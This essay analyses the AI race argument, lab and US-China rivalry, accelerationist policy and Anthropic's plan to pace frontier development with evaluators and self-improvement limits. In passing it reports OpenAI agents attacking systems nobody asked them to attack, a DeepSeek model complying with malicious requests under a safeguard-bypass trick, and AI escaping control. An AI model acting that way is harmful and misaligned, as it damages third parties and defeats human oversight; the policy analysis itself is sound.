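# The AI race as an argument: competition between labs, US-China rivalry and the case for speeding up frontier AI

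## What the race argument says and who makes it

The race argument is the claim that a company or a country must develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster, or at least must not slow down, because a rival would otherwise take the lead. The rival may be another AI company, but in American politics it is most often China. The argument is older than most of the companies that now build the strongest systems, and several of their founders used a version of it to explain why they were working on a technology they feared.

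### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. The companies that train them are called labs, though most are now large businesses. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on the American side, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

Labs compete above all for compute, the computing power available for training and running models. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, explained in an interview with Fortune, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), that models keep improving, almost without limit, as they are given more compute. Spending has grown accordingly. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. In an email published by OpenAI (2024), he estimated that less than $10 billion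 of hardware would eventually be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In September 2026, Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cited a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American economic output the following year.

Only a few firms can make the best chips for this work, so governments can restrict access to them through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries. But a developer short of chips has other ways to catch up. One is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain part of its ability cheaply. A similar practice came up in court in 2026, when lawyers asked Elon Musk why he had used OpenAI's technology to train xAI's. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*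 reports his reply that using other AIs to "validate" one's own is standard practice, which is narrower than distillation. A developer can also start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Amodei's group at OpenAI believed that using more compute to scale up a model would make it more capable but would not set its values. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, though the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry. If each model speeds up work on the next, a lab that is a few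 months ahead may pull further away, whereas in most industries the followers would close the gap.

"Lead" can mean being months ahead in model capability, having more compute, or using the models more widely, and a country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

### The argument in numbered steps

Few people who use the argument state all of it. Written out, it runs:

1. A rival will build powerful AI whatever we do.
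2. Whoever leads gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than ours.
4. Slowing down costs us the lead.
5. So we should speed up, or at least not slow.

People state the first premise most often. When a 2023 open letter asked labs to pause, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, thought the request made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here" (Fortune, 2023). Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. This belief is weaker than the first premise needs to be for the race argument. It is compatible with a twenty-year delay, but the argument requires a rival close enough behind to profit from a pause.

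The advantage claimed in Premise 2 ranges from a few good years of profits or a military edge to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Much depends on whether the advantage would be lasting. Distillation and open-weight models erode a lead, while recursive self-improvement, if it goes as some expect, would preserve or widen it.

Premise 3 is a judgment about character, and it depends on who "we" are. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that China is second only to the United States in AI capability and that its autocratic government runs a "high-tech surveillance state". The essay also names AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk, which Amodei admitted was awkward for a chief executive to write. Someone can firmly accept premise 3 about Beijing and still doubt it when one American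 lab applies it to another.

The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, states premise 4. Martin explains the labs' version of the worry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defect. But Martin also describes the labs as unwilling to slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not take advantage, which is a weaker claim. If such an assurance would be enough, the labs' situation is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would willingly slow down once it trusted the other to do so. Premise 4 would then be true only of a lab or country that slows down by itself.

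Suppose premises 1 to 4 are all true. The conclusion still does not follow, because speed may carry dangers of its own and none of the four premises mentions them. Let *p* be the amount by which speeding up lowers the chance that the rival ends up ahead, and *H* the extra harm of a rival's lead. Let *r* be the amount by which speeding up raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, and *C* the harm of that catastrophe. Speeding up then makes sense only if

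*p* × *H* > *r* × *C*.

If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a rival's lead, a speed-up that cuts the rival's chance of leading by ten percentage points is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than one point. Nobody knows these numbers. In the 2023 interview Amodei put the chance that AI goes wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", but that is a guess at the total risk, not the risk added by speeding up. The same test applies to the weaker conclusion that we should at least not slow down, except that it compares the risk at the present pace with the risk at a slower one.

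The main camps in the debate differ over which steps of the argument they accept. People who want the United States to speed up and beat China accept every step and take *r* to be small. Others want to keep the lead, use it to set norms, and slow down only as far as the lead allows. They accept the first three premises but limit premise 4, because a leader who is some months ahead can use some of that time for safety and still lead. Critics who say that racing defeats its own purpose deny premise 2, on the grounds that a developer gains nothing lasting from an AI it cannot control. They also insist that the argument include the dangers of speed, which it leaves out. Critics who call the race story wrong or self-serving mostly attack premise 1, because they doubt that Beijing is running the race Americans describe. Some also doubt premise 3, because the people who assert it have a stake in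 the conclusion. People who think the rivals can agree to slow down together reject the words "whatever we do", because they think the rival's pace depends partly on ours.

### How the labs came to race each other

The labs' rivalry began with Google. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London lab under Demis Hassabis that was working toward AGI. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email contains premises 1 and 3 almost word for word. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman.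 OpenAI was announced that December.

Histories of the company often name DeepMind as the lab OpenAI meant to counter. The emails largely support this, though Altman named only Google in his 2015 proposal. By February 2016, Musk was warning colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success rose every year and asking for "a high sense of urgency". In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that they both feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's later testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk was a litigant recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier, so the 2015 email is better evidence of what the founders, or at least Altman, wanted.

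Within two years, OpenAI had gone from being a counterweight to competing for the lead itself. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever listed what OpenAI would need to build *safe* AGI, including the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Two months later, he applied premise 3 to OpenAI's own side. Musk was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit company, and Sutskever objected that this could make Musk the dictator OpenAI existed to prevent.

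The reasons Anthropic's founders gave at the time for leaving OpenAI had little to do with beating anyone. Amodei said in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI believed both in scaling models up and in the need for alignment work, trusted one another, and left to do both. Time's *Inside Anthropic* gives much the same explanation ("It all comes down to trust"), and Amodei would not say whether that implied distrust of the colleagues who stayed. He sets out a fuller theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a careful lab can reduce the industry's total risk because others will copy its safety methods and compete for the staff who care about them. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also concedes that the method works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates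 the field". The theory therefore gives even a safety-minded lab a reason to stay near the front.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later criticized both OpenAI and Google. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) cites a Nevada filing that shows X.AI Corp. was created on March 9, 2023, the same month Musk joined the call for a pause. TechCentral reports that in April he accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and Page of not taking safety seriously, and promised a "third option". The motive he gave at xAI's launch in July was little more than premise 1. He said he would pause digital superintelligence if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

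OpenAI's founders and Musk thus drew a conclusion slightly different from step 5. Believing the technology was coming anyway, they decided to enter the race. Each new lab added another capable competitor, which gave the next founder more reason to think that no single lab's restraint would matter.

### How the states came into it

The rivalry between states is more publicly documented. On July 20, 2017, China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and justified its hurry by pointing to other developed countries that already treated AI as a matter of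 national security. This is Beijing's version of the race argument, though the plan deals at least as much with economic growth and public services. The State Council also acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips.

In September of the same year, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world". Russia has not been a serious contender since, but people often quote the remark in support of premise 2.

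On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, exploiting a weakness that China's State Council had listed five years earlier. Such controls slow the rival, so in principle the leader can keep its lead without speeding up.

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. After R1, it was hard to argue in Washington that no rival was close, though people still disagree about how far behind China was then and is now.

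### Where the two rivalries meet

Labs regularly defend their race with one another by pointing to the race with China. An early example dates from July 21, 2017, the day after China released its AI plan, when Musk forwarded a news article about the plan to Sutskever and to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," Musk wrote, adding that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit research to a for-profit company with its own hardware and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. When OpenAI published these emails in December 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit over its corporate structure, it added that the United States must remain the global leader in AI. Amodei makes a similar argument for a different purpose in the November 2026 essay, which rejects a halt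 to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The move appeals because it is much easier to persuade people of premise 3 when the rival is a one-party state than when it is another company in San Francisco. On the day xAI launched, Musk suggested that Beijing might join an international framework on AI, arguing that no government wants a superintelligence to unseat it. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, replied that such fears would not slow China's efforts enough, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control".

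Still, the race with China does not justify the race between American labs. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI did not, America's lead over China in model capability could stay the same. The Chinese threat is a reason for some American lab to stay ahead, but not necessarily for four of them to race each other. The remedies also differ. Congress can bind every American lab with one law, and can allow them to coordinate where that is now legally difficult, but no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments. The 1,386 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July did not separate the two races when they wrote that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to back an international effort.

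By that autumn, some of the labs in the race were asking for it to be slowed. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeal on September 9. Days later, Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, but without stopping. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours.

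## The case for speeding up to beat China

Donald Trump answered the labs' appeal within a day of Amodei's essay. On September 13, 2026, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. The next day he repeated the line in capitals on Truth Social, his social network. The line is premise 2 of the race argument. Trump left the rest of the argument to others, some of whom had been making it for years.

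### From a Manhattan Project to an Action Plan

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays on AGI that included a chapter titled "The free world must prevail". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes the race but cites the chapter among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Anyone who believes that will think almost any harm or risk from racing is justified.

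In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted the program to serve the United States alone, whereas Altman had wanted his own Manhattan Project to serve the whole world.

The argument also had support outside Trump's party. The investor Mark Cuban, who campaigned for Trump's opponent that autumn, told CNBC that America's place in the world depended on its ability to invest in AI. "Whoever wins AI has the best military," he said (Ma, 2024).

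Trump's government left the work to companies and tried to remove obstacles for them, rather than build a Manhattan Project. On taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order on AI oversight and told his agencies to write a plan for keeping American dominance (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A day after attending the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. It aimed to speed up innovation, strengthen infrastructure and assert American leadership in diplomacy and security, according to the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

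### The lead that nobody can win back

The argument for haste is strongest if a lost lead can never be regained. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column of September 17, takes this version from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Thiessen argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could have caught up by producing them faster, because missiles, unlike AI, don't help design their successors.

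AI is becoming a tool for making AI. Better models make research more productive, so their successors arrive sooner, and the side with the stronger model also improves faster. The side behind can hire more people and buy more chips, but it is doing its research with a weaker tool. Past some point, Brose says, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up".

Only part of Brose's conclusion follows without further premises. Suppose two countries go through the same series of improvements, one of them six months after the other. The leader's AI doubles in ability over the first six months, again over the next three, and again over the next six weeks. When the follower starts, the leader is twice as capable. Four and a half months later, it is nearly five times as capable. Yet the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader did. So Brose is right that the follower never catches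 up through its own research and that a short lag can become a huge gap in ability, but self-improvement does not by itself lengthen the lag. To defeat the follower permanently, the leader must use those six months to do something that cannot be undone, such as disabling its rival's weapons or cutting off its compute.

A follower may also move faster than the leader did, because it can copy. Distillation and espionage both shorten the lag. *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) cites experts who put the American lead in January 2026 at only a few months. The argument holds only if copying stops working, or becomes too slow to matter, once AI does most of the research.

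The argument is also odd because, if leads become unrecoverable and America is ahead, China is the one that should despair. To justify urgency, Thiessen has to assume that America's lead can still be overturned, so that a slowdown now could let China enter the self-improving stage first. That fear is reasonable if the lead is short and the stage is near, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry if America is years ahead or self-improvement is still far off.

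Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reaches the same conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. In his letter *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), he writes that labs copy and absorb innovations "within months". But he argues that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model, either overall or at a given price. He concludes that any policy that delays American releases, even by a month, could put American leadership at significant risk. Yet if innovations spread that quickly, a country that falls a month behind can catch up. Zuckerberg's premise supports constantly hurrying to keep customers, but it gives little reason to think that a single delay would decide which country leads this century.

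### What the winner would gain

The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who writes on China, predicting that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". On this view, AI is a general input, like electricity, and will change every industry and army at once. An economy that adopts better AI grows faster, which pays for more compute and weapons. Trump makes the economic part of the case most often, and has called AI bigger than the internet.

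Both the US and China have nuclear weapons, and a somewhat better army would not take away the other side's power to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear advanced AI might do so, by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. That would be a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues also note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, the military advantage from AI would still be worth having, but it would be closer to that of better aircraft than to a decisive one.

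Elliot Leavy, whose column called the slowdown a gift to China, says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He concedes that China already leads in the second contest, citing three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. He thinks Amodei's plan would make America lose both contests. Checkpoints before release would delay the most capable models, and the plan assumes that a model's owner can withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it.

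### What follows for policy

People who hold this view draw four main policies from it, and the Trump administration has pursued all of them.

The first is light regulation, and Zuckerberg offers the most detailed version. He would have labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems, so that security work doesn't delay the release. According to Garekar, an order Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord in late September that leaves them mostly to police themselves, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

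The administration's actions have been less consistent than its doctrine. In the same month as the order, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because no law on AI safety existed. If a month's delay can endanger the lead, as Zuckerberg reckons, the administration accepted a substantial setback for the sake of safety.

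David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objects to the labs' request for common rules more than to caution itself. Garekar quotes mid-September posts in which Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Sacks wrote that a lab frightened by its own unreleased models is free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Letting one lab slow down is consistent with wanting to beat China, as long as another American lab carries on. But Sacks does not address Amodei's worry about what other labs would do in the meantime.

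The second policy is to override state laws on AI. In December 2025 Trump wrote that America was beating all countries but would not be for long if fifty states, "many of them bad actors", each had their own rules and approvals. Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement* quotes the post. He signed an executive order on the matter that month. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, he also argued that China could gain ground because it moves faster and sets lighter barriers. A company that must meet many different standards does spend time on legal work that it could spend on models. This is a good argument for a single national rulebook, but because the problem is that the rules differ, it has no bearing on how strict that rulebook should be.

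The third is to build data centres and power supply faster. Zuckerberg thinks the United States and its allies are ahead in chip design and behind in construction. He says China brings more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week. That figure is probably wrong, because it implies some 26 gigawatts a year, several times the rate at which China has been finishing reactors in recent years. But China does add electricity supply of all kinds much faster than America does. Trump argues that local resistance to data centres helps China. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that communities which refuse them will be "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. In remarks that Grabien's *Trump* transcribes, he also suggested, without giving evidence, that China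 was paying to promote the opposition. The complaints that ABC News lists are about farmland, water and electricity bills, which people have reason to object to without foreign funding. The administration has partly conceded the complaint about bills. Its Ratepayer Protection Pledge requires AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" their own power, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*.

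The fourth policy is to export American AI, so that other countries come to depend on it. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers* that most businesses do not need the best model, and that one with 80 percent of the ability at 20 percent of the cost will win far more of the market. He fears that cheap Chinese models will become the default around the world while America guards its lead at the frontier, and he wants American models and computing to become the global standard first. This is Leavy's second way of winning, and speed at the frontier contributes to it only indirectly, and less than lower prices would.

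### Where its holders disagree

This camp disagrees most about whether to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia could legally sell there before. Tuquero reports that critics say the sales erode the American lead. Zuckerberg's letter supports the critics' side, since he credits export controls with slowing foreign labs and wants the controls to continue. Anthropic disagrees with most of this camp on other questions, but it also supports the controls and considers them "incredibly successful".

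The case for selling American chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers as customers who depend on American technology. Leamer warns that export controls on their own could push China towards self-sufficiency and inspire a rival chip industry that other countries might turn to. He does not ask for chip sales, however, and he supports stricter enforcement against smuggling.

Which side is right depends on what winning means. If the race ends when somebody's AI starts to improve itself, compute is the main thing the rival lacks, and selling it shortens the seller's lead when that lead matters most. Selling can make sense if the race is a long contest for markets, much as it does for other exports. Trump's slogan covers both contests, but the H200 decision is hard to reconcile with a belief in Brose's unrecoverable lead.

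Distillation causes a similar split. Leamer would "absolutely" defend American models against it. Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", because he thinks American open-weight models cannot win without it. He also does not want Washington to restrict Chinese open-weight models, since this would leave Americans with worse tools.

At least one China hawk rejects the whole strategy. A commentary in the Daily Caller (2025), republished by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that innovating first has already failed. It says Beijing takes the best technology, re-engineers it cheaply and wins on scale, whatever America does to protect it, and cites DeepSeek's use of distillation as proof. It calls the contest "a fight, where size matters", and wants Washington to defend its home market from Chinese products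 instead of trying to stay ahead in technology. If the commentary is correct about copying, Brose's argument fails because it depends on the follower being unable to catch up, and speeding up would gain America very little.

### If the AI escapes its owner too

The most serious objection is that an AI capable of securing an unrecoverable lead might also escape its owners' control. The case for such a lead assumes that AI will improve itself so quickly that a rival superpower, with its own laboratories and thousands of engineers, can never catch up. The AI's owners would then have little reason to expect to keep up either, since they are slower than the rival's machines and would have to check the work of a system that no other system can match. The stronger the case for an unrecoverable lead, therefore, the greater the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with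 superintelligence might place itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that if the AI escapes control, "it might itself become the hierarchy".

On September 14, Trump told a conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world" and called warnings about AI a hoax. In a post that morning, quoted in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026), he claimed that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. That power might restrain a company, but it does not help against a system that the company itself cannot control.

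Sacks accused labs of wanting to slow down partly because they face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. If so, they already have a reason to be careful without new rules. Liability works when the company and the courts survive the harm, so it should make labs careful about cyberattacks. It gives them less reason to avoid a catastrophe with damages many times what they own, since they cannot pay more than they have.

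Trump also told reporters in Ireland that winning would help address the risks, and this contains the camp's best reply. If a Chinese lab is going to build the same self-improving system a few months later, American restraint will not save anyone from it. The extra risk *r* from American speed in the inequality *p* × *H* > *r* × *C* is then small, because most of the danger comes whatever America does. The reply depends on premise 1 holding in full, with a rival who is close behind and would not slow down if America did. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. The reply also works only against America slowing down alone, and Amodei had asked for negotiations with China as well.

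Zuckerberg takes the objection more seriously than the others do, and states it himself. He writes that any lab that does not let its AI direct substantial compute towards improving itself will fall behind, and that a system that did so might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. That system could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes a balance of power in which several labs reach this stage at about the same time and together build so much compute that most of the world's machine intelligence still works on goals people have set.

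Zuckerberg's own figure suggests that a balance of power would be hard to keep. With a hundredfold gain, a system running on one percent of the world's compute would match all the rest. If labs reserved 90 percent of compute for people's goals and gave a tenth to self-improvement, that tenth would still supply more than 90 percent of the effective intelligence, unless the gains quickly reached everybody else's AI too. The balance therefore depends on how fast the improvements spread. Zuckerberg writes that labs now copy one another within months, but he does not say whether that would be fast enough once an AI is improving itself. His plan also conflicts with Brose's goal of a lead that nobody can recover from, at least if a single lab holds it, because a balance of power is meant to prevent such a lead.

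Aschenbrenner replied in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to work on safety when the dangerous stage arrives. On this argument, moving fast now allows for caution later, but the leader has to slow down at some point. Brose wants America to be "as careful about it as humanly possible", yet says in the same sentence that "we cannot slow down".

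## Hold the lead, set the norms and slow only as far as the lead allows

Aschenbrenner thought a leading country should eventually use some of its lead for safety, but someone has to decide when and how much. Anthropic and Amodei developed an answer during 2026. They agree with those who want to beat China that democracies must stay ahead, but they also want American labs to start slowing down now, by no more than the lead allows.

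### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, released on May 14, 2026, describes two ways the contest with China might look in 2028, when the company expects AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a data center".

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China cannot match what American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys AI in its economy and armed forces faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba use their data centres to sell cheap, adequate AI across poorer countries.

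American labs still have the better models in the second scenario, so the two scenarios differ mainly in the size of the lead. Anthropic thinks the size of the lead depends on whether Washington stops Chinese labs from getting access to American chips and distilling American models. Chinese labs smuggle the chips or use them remotely in foreign data centres. Remote use is legal because export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access. The labs distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the remote-access gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper appeared.

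Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It prefers to describe a lasting contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks capability first and claims that a government with a new military capability can field it "in weeks, not years".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacks that claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, export controls have time to backfire in the way Leamer fears. Ding also mocks Anthropic for always expecting transformative AI in about two years. That complaint now looks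 weaker than his point about diffusion, because by September, according to Amodei, AI was advancing much faster. But militaries would still have to put even a model that does excellent research to use in tanks, supply depots and command posts, and Ding's history is relevant to how long that could take.

### Why the leader should get to set the rules

Anthropic wants a lead because it believes the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for everyone's AI. The *2028* paper suggests several ways this could happen. A long lead gives democracies time to write rules before anyone else has comparable models. Countries that buy American AI also get the values its makers built in, and they have a reason to join the coalition that sets the standards. Beijing also has more reason to bargain with a country that is far ahead.

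To show that it matters who sets the rules, Anthropic cites the record of Chinese labs. As of 2025, only three of the top thirteen had published any safety evaluation results. American government testers found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that safeguards differed, but they don't show that a longer American lead would improve Chinese safeguards, and people dispute how far the leader's norms spread.

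Ding doubts that American and Chinese AI are separate enough for one side's values to win. The American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it once offered a version of the Chinese model R1 with the censorship trained out. Perplexity changed R1's norms without having built the model. Whoever adapts and runs a model, especially an open-weight one, therefore has some of the power to set its norms, and a lead at the frontier does little to secure that part of the power.

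Amodei makes the same claim about companies when he describes a "race to the top". In Part 2 of his essay, he says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, challenges Amodei over his admission that a leading lab also speeds up the field. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a lab in second place can still pull its rivals towards better safety practices, though less powerfully. Being first therefore adds only some extra influence, which has to be weighed against the extra speed. Mowshowitz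 also thinks that even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate, which makes the trade-off worse. Amodei replies that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and that it has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't show how much faster the field moved because Anthropic was in front.

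Countries face the same trade. A better American model gives democracies more influence, and gives Chinese labs something better to distil.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

For years Amodei wanted governments to hurry. In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic called for more urgency and said the next summit should focus on subjects including "the need for democracies to keep the lead". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

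By June Amodei thought his earlier requests, such as transparency laws, chip controls and better data on jobs, were "not enough", though he wrote that they had "felt like all that was possible". In July he signed the lab employees' appeal for an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September.

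Amodei gives two reasons for the change. One is the speed of progress since the summer, as recursive self-improvement gets under way. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

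Amodei doesn't think the people who asked for a pause in 2023 were right at the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so there was little to learn from them about the dangers to come. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

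This is a decent argument that a month of delay is worth more now than in 2023. Even then, governments could have used a month to train inspectors, pass laws and open a channel to Beijing, all of which Amodei now wants done quickly. He also still worries about authoritarian countries, which limits what he is willing to propose.

### The plan

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

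The first step is to embed outside evaluators in each frontier lab. These experts, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, would have roughly the same access as the lab's own employees. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of the other labs. The later steps depend on this one because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody outside the company can tell whether it is being kept.

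Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

Global coordination is the last and vaguest step. The United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. In Part 2, Amodei combines this with "holding the line on export controls".

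That combination annoyed Beijing. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the September essay as proof that America seeks "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the lead over it. Anthropic argues in the *2028* paper that talks go best from a position of strength. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, though he accepts that they may be worth it. Both effects are plausible, because China has more to gain from a deal when it is far behind, but the methods used to get that lead also give it less reason to trust the United States.

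In November, Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for American legislation, with five principles:

1. Risk assessments. A lab must assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing by government agencies or by organisations they license.
3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier lab.
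4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier. Here Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

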